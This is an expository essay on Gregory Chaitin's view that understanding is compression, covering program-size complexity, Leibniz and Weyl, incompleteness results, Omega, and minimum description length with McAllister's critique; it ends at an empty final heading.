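# Gregory Chaitin's thesis that comprehension is compression

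## Leibniz's random points and Chaitin's idea of a theory as a program

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin holds that to comprehend something is to compress it. In his account, a scientific theory is a computer program that calculates the observations, and the program explains them only if it is much shorter than they are. If no shorter program exists, the observations have no explanation.

The claim comes from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how long a program must be to produce a given output. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. Much later, Chaitin found what he regards as the same idea in the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, which the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in 1686. Since 2002 he has presented his thesis as an exact version of Leibniz's remark.

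### Short programs and patternless strings

A bit is one binary digit, 0 or 1. Any finite record of observations can be written as a string of bits, and so can a program, the list of instructions that a computer carries out. A theory written as a program can therefore be measured in the same unit as its data. The *program-size complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and halts, in a programming language fixed beforehand. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic information content. The program may use any amount of time and memory. A string is *incompressible*, or algorithmically random, if no program substantially shorter than the string outputs it.

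In *The Limits of Reason*, a Scientific American article, Chaitin (2006) contrasts two numbers whose digits look equally disorderly. The first is pi, which has infinitely many digits, yet a short program can compute them one after another. To stop after exactly a million digits, the program needs little more than the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. The second number has a million digits with no pattern. They amount to about 3.3 million bits, and the shortest program that produces them has to contain every digit and an instruction to print them.

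Most strings are patternless, as a counting argument shows. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. A program at least 10 bits shorter has at most 990 bits, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁰ = 2⁹⁹¹ − 1 bit strings up to that length. Each program outputs at most one string, so these programs can produce fewer than 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, of the 1,000-bit strings. The same bound holds at other lengths, and the fraction falls quickly as the saving grows. Fewer than 1 string in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. But one can almost never prove that a particular long string belongs to the incompressible majority, a limit that became Chaitin's main subject.

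The definition depends only on the string, not on how it was produced. An essay in the review Inference uses this point to distinguish algorithmic from physical randomness. A fair coin can land tails 1,000 times in a row, and that outcome is as likely as any other sequence of 1,000 tosses. The process is random, but the result, written as 1,000 zeros, can be generated by a very short program.

### Ink points on a sheet of paper

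Leibniz drafted the *Discourse* when a snowstorm interrupted his work on the pumps of German silver mines. According to Chaitin's *Leibniz, Randomness & the Halting Probability* (2004), Leibniz sent a summary to the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who reacted with horror. Leibniz never sent anyone the whole text, and it appeared only long after his death. According to a scholarly introduction also called *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he first wrote the work as one continuous piece and only later divided it into 37 numbered sections, so it is fair to read sections 5 and 6, which Chaitin quotes, as one continuous argument.

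That argument concerns how God made the world. Leibniz writes that God's means are simple, while the effects are rich and varied. Nothing completely irregular happens, he says, or can even be imagined. If someone jots down points on paper at random, as fortune-tellers do in geomancy, Leibniz maintains that one can find a geometric line, following a certain rule, that passes through all the points in the order the person made them. But when a rule is extremely complex, "what is in conformity with it passes for ...", in the translation that Chaitin prints in his 2003 essay *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*. In Leibniz's view, any world that God might have created would have had some general order, and the one he chose is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena".

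Mathematicians now have routine ways to find such a line. One is Lagrange interpolation, which fits a polynomial exactly through given values. To respect the order of the points, let one polynomial give the pen's horizontal position at each moment and another its vertical position. Fifty points have a hundred coordinates, and for scattered points the two polynomials will in general need a hundred coefficients between them, so the rule is as bulky as the list of points. If the hand had moved steadily along a parabola, five coefficients would do, for fifty points or for five thousand. Some rule exists in both cases, so its mere existence cannot tell them apart. (Real measurements also contain errors, and a good curve may then pass near the points and not through them, which is a separate problem.)

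The mathematician Hermann Weyl argued in *The Open World* that saying strict laws govern nature means nothing unless one adds that the laws are mathematically simple. The notion of law, he wrote, "becomes empty when an arbitrary complication is permitted". The book consists of three lectures that Weyl gave at Yale and published in 1932, and Chaitin quotes them in his 2002 lecture *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity and irreducibility*. Weyl saw that the requirement of simplicity is hard to make precise, because the line between simple and complicated functions depends on which functions a mathematician takes as basic. A sine wave is one short formula if the sine is a basic function, and an infinite sum of powers if it is not. Weyl had no measure of simplicity to offer, and the philosopher Karl Popper later suggested that interest in the problem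 had declined because Weyl's analysis left so little hope of solving it.

Chaitin lists two changes in his answer: he measures complexity in bits, and he replaces the equation with a binary program. The sizes of a theory and its data can then be compared directly. If Leibniz's sheet is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 positions, each point takes 20 bits to record, and fifty points in order take 1,000. By the counting argument, fewer than 1 in 512 of all possible scatters has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the plain list. Leibniz sensed that a random scatter needs a complex rule, and the arithmetic shows how rare the exceptions are. Weyl's difficulty partly returns in the choice of programming language. Chaitin assumes that this choice matters little, but concedes that the assumption is debatable.

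### From a pin on the moon to the Bonn lecture

Chaitin came up with the idea without knowingly drawing on Leibniz. In 1962, as a schoolboy, he took an entrance exam for a science programme at Columbia University. One essay question asked what you should conclude if you find a pin on the moon. Chaitin (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory Some Recollections*, remembers answering that somebody must have been there before you. He reasoned that a pin is recognisably artificial because a small program is enough to produce it. He added in passing that something is random if it can't be compressed into a smaller program, and then forgot about the definition.

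The idea came back to Chaitin in 1965, when he was an undergraduate at City College in New York and was reading John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on the game of matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices agree. The best strategy in their theory is to toss the coin, and they remark in a footnote that game theory therefore seems to require real chance in the world. Chaitin thought the choices could instead be so unstructured that no player could compute them from the theory. Claude Shannon's theory of communication gave him the link between randomness and messages that no code can shorten, and Alan Turing's universal machine, the abstract model of a general-purpose computer, gave him the most general decoder. His paper appeared in two parts, in 1966 and 1969.

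All this concerns randomness, but in the 2003 essay Chaitin says his work started from the idea of a theory as a program. Both accounts can be true. In a 2021 interview, Mind Matters' *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?*, he says that he was already interested in the philosophy of science when he published an early paper in 1970, but expected its readers not to care. Four years later, in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin 1974), he examined the scientific method in terms of program size.

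However, Solomonoff thought of theories as programs before Chaitin did. In 1960 Solomonoff was trying to measure the simplicity of scientific theories, and he had already described laws as compact codings of data. Chaitin credits him with being the first to publish the idea of program size, though without a definition of randomness. In the Mind Matters interview, Chaitin says that Solomonoff cared about prediction, while he himself wanted to know whether a given string of bits has structure and what mathematics can prove about that question. Chaitin (2023), in *Philosophical Mathematics*, grants that Solomonoff was most interested in analyzing the scientific method. The difference matters for the thesis because someone who predicts must say how the string continues, whereas a program in Chaitin's definition only has to reproduce the given string and halt.

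Chaitin read the *Discourse* in 2002. The German philosophical society had invited him to speak at its congress in Bonn, and while preparing he reread a passage in Weyl's *The Open World* that he had come across a few years earlier, which led him to Leibniz. As a teenager, before he worked out his own theory, he had read another of Weyl's books, *Philosophy of Mathematics and Natural Science*, which he says contains a similar but less sharp discussion. In the 2023 book Chaitin maintains that none of the field's three founders knew what Leibniz had written. He notes that the title of the *Discourse* is hard to recognise in *Philosophy of Mathematics and Natural Science* because it was translated from French into German and then into English. The idea may therefore have reached him early without his knowing its source, though he does not claim that it did.

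The Bonn lecture states the thesis in full. Chaitin presents a series of diagrams, each with an input and an output. A theory yields experimental data, axioms yield theorems, and a program yields a string. In each case, the size of the smallest input that produces a given output measures that output's complexity. He also responds to an objection from the physicist Max Born, who distrusted attempts to find the laws of nature by pure thought. Chaitin replies that the universe may be complicated, and that the emphasis on simplicity may reveal more about human minds than about the world, but that simplicity would still be what people mean by understanding.

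Chaitin's later texts keep much the same thesis but add reasons and applications. In the 2003 essay, he applies it to mathematics. He argues that each bit of an irreducible axiom is a free assumption with even odds of being right, so a theory with fewer bits of axioms has fewer chances of being wrong. *Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin 2005), his Turing lecture in Sweden, presents program size as the answer to Weyl's question. One reader had objected that people understood things before computers existed. Chaitin answers that they did, but could not measure how well they understood them.

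His popular book *Meta Math!*, published the same year, contains a different-sounding test: you understand something only if you can program it yourself. This test is weak unless the program must also be short, since anyone can write a program that prints a list of digits. Chaitin adds that requirement in his 2006 Scientific American article, where he writes that a theory the same size as its data is worthless because even the most random data have a theory of that size. In the 2023 book, the best theory of a string is still the smallest program that outputs it, which Chaitin calls an elegant program.

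### How much of this is in Leibniz

Chaitin reports that the articles he has seen by philosophy professors criticise the passage as confused and ambiguous, but he admires Leibniz for having found the central issue. The Leibniz scholar Richard Arthur has since critically examined the ideas that Leibniz supposedly anticipated. *Leibniz as a precursor to Chaitin’s Algorithmic Information Theory* (Arthur, 2021) considers, among others, the idea of a computer program, a measure of complexity in terms of information, and irreducibility. The 1686 text supports some of these better than others, so it helps to treat them separately.

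There is good circumstantial evidence for connecting Leibniz with the idea of a theory as a program, since he built a calculating machine and worked out binary arithmetic. But Chaitin acknowledges that Leibniz never connected this work to his remark about the points, and the rule in the *Discourse* is for a geometric line. Chaitin's French edition and the English translation he uses both describe a line whose "notion" is constant and uniform. Chaitin takes this for a misprint and changes it to "motion", so that the curve runs through the points at constant speed. The original wording also makes sense, though, as saying that one unchanging concept defines the whole line. That reading is, if anything, closer to the idea of a single program that generates the data.

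Leibniz expresses a notion of complexity in the words *fort composée*, but gives no way to measure it. He also uses simplicity somewhat differently from Chaitin. Chaitin holds the data fixed and looks for the smallest program, while Leibniz's God also chooses the phenomena and wants them as rich as simple hypotheses allow. The best part of Chaitin's case is that both compare a small set of principles with a large set of effects.

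Leibniz's text counts against reading irreducibility into it. He insists that nothing is irregular, then immediately adds that what follows a very complex rule *passes* for irregular. For him the scattered points do have a law, and they illustrate his claim that any possible world would be orderly. Weyl starts from the same fact but argues that, because every scatter of points obeys some rule, obeying a rule means nothing unless the rule's complexity is limited. Chaitin credits Leibniz with Weyl's step when he writes that Leibniz "essentially" states that a theory must be simpler than its data or explain nothing. Chaitin's translation makes this reading easier, because "passes for irregular" becomes "passes for random" near the end of the 2003 essay. *Random sequences, incompleteness and information*, a 2025 book chapter, opens with that wording as a quotation from Leibniz.

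Leibniz also held that everything has a reason, even if only God can see it. A string with no explanation would violate that principle, and Chaitin says Leibniz might have questioned the principle if he had put his own ideas together. The requirement that a theory be shorter than its data therefore has to be justified by Weyl's and Chaitin's arguments.

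## The argument that only a shorter program explains

Chaitin's thesis rests on a five-step argument. He does not number the steps, but all five are in his 2005 Turing lecture.

1. A theory is a program that outputs the data.
2. Every finite set of data has a program of about its own size, which simply prints it.
3. Having a theory therefore means nothing unless the theory is much shorter than the data.
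4. The more a theory compresses the data, the better we understand them.
5. Data that no shorter program outputs have no explanation.

No one disputes the second step, because such a program needs only an instruction to print, followed by the data. Each of the other steps depends on an assumption that Chaitin or his critics have questioned.

### Theories as finite programs

In the Bonn lecture, *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin 2002), Chaitin admits that algorithmic information theory makes many hidden assumptions, including that everything is digital. Physicists mostly describe the world with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, whereas his theory allows only discrete computation. He leaves open whether the universe is discrete or continuous. The question matters little for reproducing measurements, because an instrument records finitely many digits and a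 program can usually solve a continuous equation to that precision.

He also assumes a fixed language in which no new concepts ever appear. The mathematician Françoise Chaitin-Chatelin pressed him on this, and he calls the assumption "extremely embarrassing" for mathematical theories, since all human languages and fields of thought change. Programming languages change too, and with them the length of the program for a given task. He defends formal theories as a fantasy worth taking seriously for a while, because something goes wrong with them even on their own terms.

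That defence suits his theorems about the limits of proof better than it suits science, where a new concept is often the whole advance. Max Born argued in 1943 that a gifted mathematician might have constructed Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism by pure thought, but would have had no idea how to apply them to the real world, because notions such as potential and field vector are not given in advance. Chaitin's model can accommodate part of this. A program in a general-purpose language may define any computable concept it needs, and the definition adds to its length, but program size gives no method for finding the concept.

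### Shorter in which language?

According to the third step, the printing program fails to explain because of its length. One could also say it fails because it predicts nothing. Chaitin himself, in the Bonn lecture, quotes von Neumann, who wanted a theory to cover phenomena that nobody had considered when it was devised. On that view, a theory has to predict, and its length is secondary.

In practice the two demands mostly go together. Suppose an astronomer adds a night of observations to the record of a planet. A program that prints the record from a list grows by the full length of the new entries. A program that calculates the orbit can already calculate them and needs only a later stopping date. So a theory that predicts well gets shorter relative to its data as observations accumulate. The match is imperfect, because a short program could reproduce the record so far and still go wrong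 the next night.

"Shorter" also needs a language in which to measure length, and here Weyl's old difficulty returns. The standard answer is the *invariance theorem*. Take two universal languages, A and B, each able to express any computation. Someone can write an interpreter for B in language A: a program that reads any B program and carries it out. In his 2003 essay Chaitin writes this as U(πp) = C(p), where U is the universal computer, C is the computer to imitate, p is a program for C, and π is a fixed prefix that tells U how to imitate C. The prefix does not depend on p. If K(x) stands for the program-size complexity of a string x, it follows that

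K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + a and K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + b,

where a and b are the lengths of the two interpreters. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than a constant c, the larger of a and b, whatever the string.

Suppose that c is 2,000 bits. For a billion bits of data, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most two millionths of the length of the data. For fifty ink points that take 1,000 bits to list, c is twice the size of the data, so the theorem gives no useful bound. One can always rig the language to give the points a short program. Let the program "0" print the fifty points, and let "1" followed by any ordinary program run that program. This language is still universal and makes every ordinary program only one bit longer, but it gives the fifty points a one-bit theory, however messy they are.

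Anyone would call it cheating to build the data into the language, but excluding such languages requires saying which languages are natural. That is close to Weyl's question about which functions are basic. The verdict "no explanation" is therefore firm only for data much longer than the interpreters between the languages one is willing to consider.

### Programs too slow to run or too dense to read

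The fourth step turns compression into a scale of understanding. Chaitin's scale ignores time. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* he defines complexity by the smallest program, "no matter how slow". He defends this choice in the Bonn lecture by arguing that simple laws need not yield quick predictions, and that the world may appear complex because a long chain of deductions separates the basic laws from everyday experience. He considers the complexity of ideas more significant than the effort of calculation, and he thinks including time would destroy an elegant theory.

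A short program can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. With unlimited time, it would produce a table of the best move in every position, too large for anyone to write down. If program size measures comprehension, someone who has this program comprehends the table almost perfectly. But a beginner who has just learned the rules has nearly the same program and does not understand why a strong player gives up a pawn.

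Chaitin's reasoning suggests that the beginner knows the law behind the table and lacks only its consequences, much as a physicist may know the equations of a fluid without being able to calculate its turbulence. This distinction is sensible for the fundamental laws of nature, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding chess or turbulence.

A program may also be short and fast but unreadable. Chaitin's ideal theory is an *elegant* program, the shortest for its output, and he proves that no one can compress such a program much further. If a much shorter program could print the elegant one, combining it with a fixed routine that runs the printed program would produce the same final output in fewer bits than the elegant program, which is impossible. The best theory of any data is therefore itself incompressible, apart from a constant.

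If only a shorter program can explain a program, then an elegant program, the shortest that produces its output, has no explanation. That seems right for fundamental laws, since nothing deeper would explain them. It is less satisfying for someone trying to understand the program, which has no room for comments or helpful repetition. Someone might find an elegant program by blind search, run it, reproduce every observation and have no idea why it works.

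Chaitin's concession to Born makes this harder to dismiss. Born had refused to analyse the simplicity of natural laws because he thought people's ideas of simplicity develop with each new case. Chaitin grants that the emphasis on simplicity may reflect people more than the universe. But if simplicity matters because of the way human minds work, a measure of it should depend on what human minds can do, whereas program size depends on a machine with unlimited time and memory.

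### Compression in a human mind

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld says that, in a given context, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, shorter representation. By this definition, understanding depends on the person's mind as well as the representation, because she needs a mental process for unpacking it.

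His main example is a fellow student who once memorised an entire proof that a certain logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician stores much less: the general strategy of the proof, the rules of the system and enough skill to fill in the rest. For Wilkenfeld, the ability to rebuild so much from so little is understanding itself, not just an effect of it.

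Wilkenfeld does not count every compression as understanding. Someone might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a rule for that run and learn the rest by heart. This saves memory but gives no understanding, and he replies that people hardly ever store proofs that way. The system in the student's proof has a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which can define "and", "or" and "not". The philosopher Paul Humphreys had objected that such a system is more unified than ordinary logic but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld agrees, and explains that most people simply memorise it.

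Wilkenfeld judges the unreadable program similarly. He says that someone who knows only which button starts a program that makes extensive predictions does not understand much, while a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her theory. These judgements are more plausible than those based on program size, but Wilkenfeld's account is less exact. Chaitin can compare two programs by counting bits, but nobody can measure a logician's skill that way. Wilkenfeld hopes that one could in principle compare degrees of compression within a context, though he has no procedure for doing so yet.

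His account has its own difficulties. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she understands, yet she seems to have compressed nothing. He answers that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife has sat through such meetings, so she can infer more from the same sentence and understands his lateness better. That explains why his wife ranks higher, but it does not show that his daughter's understanding consists in compression.

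Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reject the claim that comprehension is compression. They compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler advances our understanding of the heavens. In their view, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. They call compression the "shadow" of this model, because one need not store what the model allows one to predict.

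Chaitin could reply that the stenographer has compressed very little. Shorthand only shortens the wording, so it would save no space if Brahe had already written his numbers as compactly as possible, whereas Kepler's laws would still save a great deal. This reply works for the stenographer and Kepler, but it does not help when two compressions are equally short and only one reflects how the planets move.

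Felipe Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, addresses this gap by keeping compression but adding structure. He proposes that what a person understands has the form of a network of linked items, which the mind can then compress. He cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about two robots with the same propositional information. One stores it as a list, and the other stores it with explicit links between the entries. Gardiner holds that the linked store is more valuable. If so, the number of bits is only part of what makes a theory illuminating.

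### What no one can prove about incompressible data

The fifth step is that data without a shorter program have no explanation. It covers only programs that reproduce the data exactly, not statistical explanations, which account for the general character of random data but not for each bit. Even with that restriction, there is an odd imbalance between finding an explanation and ruling one out.

Data can be shown to be compressible by running a short program that prints them, but showing that they are incompressible requires proving that every shorter program fails. Chaitin demonstrates that no such proof exists for data beyond a certain length. He does this by searching for programs that can be proved elegant, meaning that no shorter program produces the same output.

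Take a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deducing theorems, and assume that all its theorems are true. Let N be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates them all. Now write a program P around it, with a routine of c further bits:

- P generates the theorems one after another and ignores all of them except those which state that some particular program is elegant.
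- When P meets such a theorem about a program Q longer than N + c bits, it runs Q and prints Q's output.

P is N + c bits long, so it is shorter than Q and gives the same output. But then Q is not elegant, and the theory has proved a falsehood. Since the theory proves only truths, P never finds such a Q. A theory of N bits therefore cannot prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant. Yet elegant programs have no maximum length, because every possible output has at least one.

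The bound is not very large. For the programming language in *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculates that an N-bit theory cannot prove that any particular expression has a complexity above N + 735. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), an introduction to the subject, gives 100,000 bits as a rough ceiling for most natural choices of theory and language. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a higher complexity than that, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin concedes that one can almost never determine the complexity of anything, which makes his theory useless for practical applications though fascinating to philosophers.

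Chaitin often summarises the result by saying that it takes an N-bit theory to prove an N-bit program elegant. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), the logician Panu Raatikainen shows that N does not measure how powerful a theory is. He measures complexity by a program's place in a numbered list, and rearranges the list so that program 0 searches a theory for a proof that some number has complexity above 0, then prints that number. If the search succeeded, the number would have complexity 0. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and its limit in this numbering is zero. If the theory searched is full set theory, every weaker theory has the same limit, although set theory proves far more. Chaitin's bound still holds, but the actual limit depends on how programs are coded and does not indicate a theory's strength.

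In the Bonn lecture, Chaitin quotes a consequence that the astrophysicist John Barrow drew for physics. The search for a theory of everything is the search for an ultimate compression of the world, and "We can never prove a compression to be the ultimate one", so there might always be a simpler theory. Taken literally, "never" is too strong, because Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs only for programs longer than N + c bits. Physicists hope for a theory short enough to fit on a T-shirt, and if the program for the universe were that short, the theorem would not apply to it. Chaitin himself says that his methods work best for objects of high complexity, and that this is one reason they do not trouble Stephen Wolfram, who is looking for the universe among extremely simple programs.

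### Omega and the comparison with physics

Chaitin's strongest example of facts without a simpler reason is the number Omega, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses choose its bits. Each halting program of k bits contributes 1/2ᵏ to Omega. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1. Someone who had the first N binary digits of Omega could run all programs in parallel, add up the contributions of those that halt, and wait for the total to reach the value of those digits. Any program of up to N bits that was still running would then run forever, since its contribution would push the total past Omega. She would know the output of every halting program up to that length, and could name a string that none of them prints. A program much shorter than N bits therefore cannot produce the digits. A theory of N bits also cannot determine more than N +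 c digits of Omega, where c is a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains that such a theory would be a compression of the digits.

In his Milan lecture *The Halting Probability Omega* (Chaitin 2006), Chaitin calls the digits of Omega "true for no reason", or for no reason simpler than themselves. One can prove them by adding them as axioms, but one can prove anything that way, and he does not count it as reasoning. He infers that mathematics resembles physics. Physicists compress the results of experiments into laws, and mathematicians compress the results of calculations into axioms, but some facts in each field resist compression. He concludes that mathematicians should sometimes accept an axiom that is not self-evident because its consequences are fruitful, as physicists accept a new law. He calls this view "quasi-empirical", a term he takes from the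 philosopher Imre Lakatos.

In *interpretation of Chaitin's work* (2006), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Raatikainen objects to Chaitin's phrase "true for no reason". He argues that Chaitin confuses provability in general with provability from one set of axioms. For every digit of Omega, some axiom system proves its value. If the phrase means only that nothing less complex implies the statement, then many beautifully simple theorems are also true for no reason, because their proofs need axioms more complex than the theorems.

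Chaitin has an answer to the first point. An axiom system that simply contains the digit explains it no better than the printing program explains its data. The second point is more damaging. A statement about one digit of Omega is short, and only long runs of digits are irreducible, meaning that they can't be derived from a much shorter theory. This is a remarkable limit on what finite axioms can prove, but it does not establish that any single truth lacks a reason.

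### The Riemann hypothesis as a proposed axiom

Chaitin's 2003 essay calls the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, a possible new axiom. His Milan lecture lists versions of it among axioms already justified by their usefulness. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming it was true.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed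 it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If mathematicians had adopted the axiom in 2003, it would have been harmless but unnecessary, because the hypothesis follows from axioms they already accepted. Its useful consequences were good evidence that it was true but no evidence that it was irreducible. Chaitin's policy did not strictly require irreducibility, since he advised mathematicians to go ahead with a conjecture whenever they could not find a proof. He had also acknowledged in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* that the problem with irreducible facts is knowing that they are irreducible.

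Chaitin's measure also has a gap, since it does not account for the length of a proof. He defines the complexity of a mathematical theory as the size of the shortest program that generates all its theorems. The Riemann hypothesis was among those theorems before anyone had proved it, so proving it adds no bits to the axioms, whether the proof takes 17 million lines or 76,000. Even the text of a proof can have low complexity, because a short program could, given unlimited time, list all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that ends in the Riemann hypothesis.

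Yet a mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true gains a great deal from a version less than a two-hundredth as long, because she has far fewer steps to follow. Program size does not measure the number of steps. In the 2003 essay, Chaitin does say that the disadvantage of proving things from few axioms is that the proofs are long and may contain errors. But he treats their length as a practical problem, separate from the bits by which he measures understanding.

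## Noisy data, minimum description length and the laws of nature

Chaitin (2015), in *An Algorithmic God*, requires a theory to explain its data "bit for bit without error". But real measurements contain errors, so they scatter around any simple curve, and a program that calculates only the curve gets most of them slightly wrong. To output the measurements exactly, the program must also contain the errors, and each new measurement adds another. Statisticians handle this by counting the errors as part of the description.

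### Paying for the model and for its errors

A *two-part code* describes data D by first stating a model M and then whatever else one needs to recover D from M. The first part is L(M) bits long and the second is L(D | M) bits long. The rule of *minimum description length* is to choose the model that minimizes L(M) + L(D | M).

Suppose that Leibniz's points are a hundred readings taken at equal intervals, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each reading takes 10 bits, so a plain list takes 1,000. If all the readings lie within 2 units of a straight line, one can instead record the line and the errors. The line takes 20 bits, 10 for its starting height and 10 for its slope. Each error is one of five numbers, from −2 to 2, and takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits if the errors are encoded together. The line and its errors therefore take about 252 bits.

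A curve through every point leaves no errors, but its hundred coefficients need at least as many bits as the plain list. A parabola has one more coefficient than the line. If it kept the errors between −1 and 1, the total would fall to about 188 bits, making the parabola the better choice under the rule. If it left the errors as they were, the total would rise to 262 bits and the line would remain the better choice.

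The 252 bits recover all hundred readings exactly. Together with a fixed decoding routine, they form a program in Chaitin's sense, so a program can be shorter than its data even when the data contain errors. The errors do limit how much shorter it can be. However long the record grows, each reading takes 2.3 bits, so the description never falls below about 23 per cent of the plain list's length. For the digits of pi, this percentage falls towards zero as the number of digits grows.

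### A computable relative of program size

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length in 1978, influenced partly by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper on program size. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968. According to Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Wallace developed it without knowing about program-size complexity, the theory that Chaitin helped to found.

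No program can find the shortest program for every string. Rissanen's method avoids this problem by considering a restricted class of models, such as polynomials, whose description lengths a computer can calculate. It therefore misses regularities outside that class. If the hundred readings were successive blocks of digits of pi, a search among polynomials would not detect the pattern.

The method also allows probabilities, which Chaitin's definition of a theory excludes. If a model gives an outcome the probability p, a suitable code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so likelier outcomes take fewer bits. Suppose three-eighths of the errors are 0, a quarter are 1, a quarter are −1, and the rest are split equally between 2 and −2. The average number of bits per error falls from 2.3 to about 2.0, and the whole description shrinks to about 223 bits, not counting the few bits needed to state the probabilities.

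L(M) is harder to define, since the length of a model depends on the language and on how precisely one states the parameters. Counting parameters is not enough. Grünwald describes an experiment on two formulas from psychophysics that relate, for example, the intensity of a light to its perceived brightness. Stevens' formula is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), so both have two parameters. Researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with random errors, and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens' formula can fit a wider range of data, so it fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials even though the samples came from Fechner's.

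Rissanen's later versions penalize a class of models for this flexibility and encode the data in one part instead of two, which also saves bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the two-part code is generally not the best available. One reason is that it is redundant, since two slightly different lines, each with its own list of errors, can describe the same hundred readings.

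Minimum description length differs from Leibniz's view in that it does not assume the world is simple. Grünwald gives the example of a statistician who fits only polynomials to noisy data from an exponential curve. The rule selects a low-degree polynomial when there are few readings, and higher degrees as readings accumulate. He defends the preference for simple models as a good strategy when data are scarce. For Rissanen, noise is just the part of the data that the current model fails to compress, and another model could always compress it.

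### McAllister's case against compression

The philosopher James McAllister denies that scientific laws compress data. In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), he argues that raw data are incompressible because each reading depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern, such as friction, vibration or dirt. In his view, a law picks out a pattern that the data display with a certain amount of noise.

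One example is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which agreed with Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister considers this impressive but not compression, because the formula does not generate the measured values. Wheeler (2019) quotes his passage on this in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*. McAllister adds that he has found no documented claim by a scientist that a particular law compresses a particular data set.

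A two-part code leads to a different conclusion about Balmer's formula. A wavelength measured to six digits takes about 20 bits. If the formula is right to one part in 40,000, about 5 bits are enough to correct it, so it saves about 15 bits per line. Balmer began with four lines of the spectrum, or 80 bits. The corrections take 20 bits and the formula's one constant another 20, so the two-part code is shorter than the raw data only if the rest of the formula takes fewer than 40 bits. Whether it does depends on the programming language. But each further line saves another 15 bits, so the two-part code soon becomes shorter in any reasonable language.

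Twardy, Gardner and Dowe made the general case in a 2005 reply to McAllister. They pointed to "dozens if not hundreds of papers" that apply minimum message length to real data, on subjects from protein structure to wildfire prediction, and counted each as a counterexample.

McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that this is "enumerative compression", not algorithmic compression, because the method still records an error for every data point. An infinite data set therefore needs an infinite message with or without the law. Wheeler replied that the universe may be finite, and that even the best compression of nature may include a long list of unstructured data. A simpler answer is that the compression ratio doesn't depend on the length of the record. In the line example, each reading takes 2.3 bits instead of 10, however many readings there are. Program-size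 complexity also sets no condition on what a program contains, so a program that includes a list of errors counts like any other.

McAllister is right, though, that subtracting a simple pattern from irregular data leaves a remainder about as complex as the data were. The line in the example removes 748 bits of redundancy from the record, but the errors, which are noise, account for 232 of the 252 bits that remain.

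McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, now grants that a formula plus a list of discrepancies is typically shorter than the raw data if the formula accounts for much of their variation. He denies that this shows which patterns are real. Suppose a data set contains one pattern produced by a real cause and a spurious one that nothing produced, and the real one compresses the data better. An experimenter could keep the cause but change the disturbances around it so that the spurious pattern compresses the new data better. The cause is the same in both experiments, so he concludes that how well a pattern compresses the data doesn't indicate whether a real cause produced it.

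The argument is sound for a single data set. Over many experiments with different disturbances, however, the spurious pattern would have to keep saving bits with nothing to sustain it. McAllister would reply that every data set contains every pattern at some level of noise, and that any limit on the noise is arbitrary. The two-part code does set a limit that nobody has to choose, because a pattern must save more bits than it takes to state. But that limit depends on the amount and precision of the data. McAllister mentions that the sea stands about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. In a table rounded to the nearest ten metres, only the larger difference would be worth stating, although both have physical causes.

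### Laws of nature as algorithms

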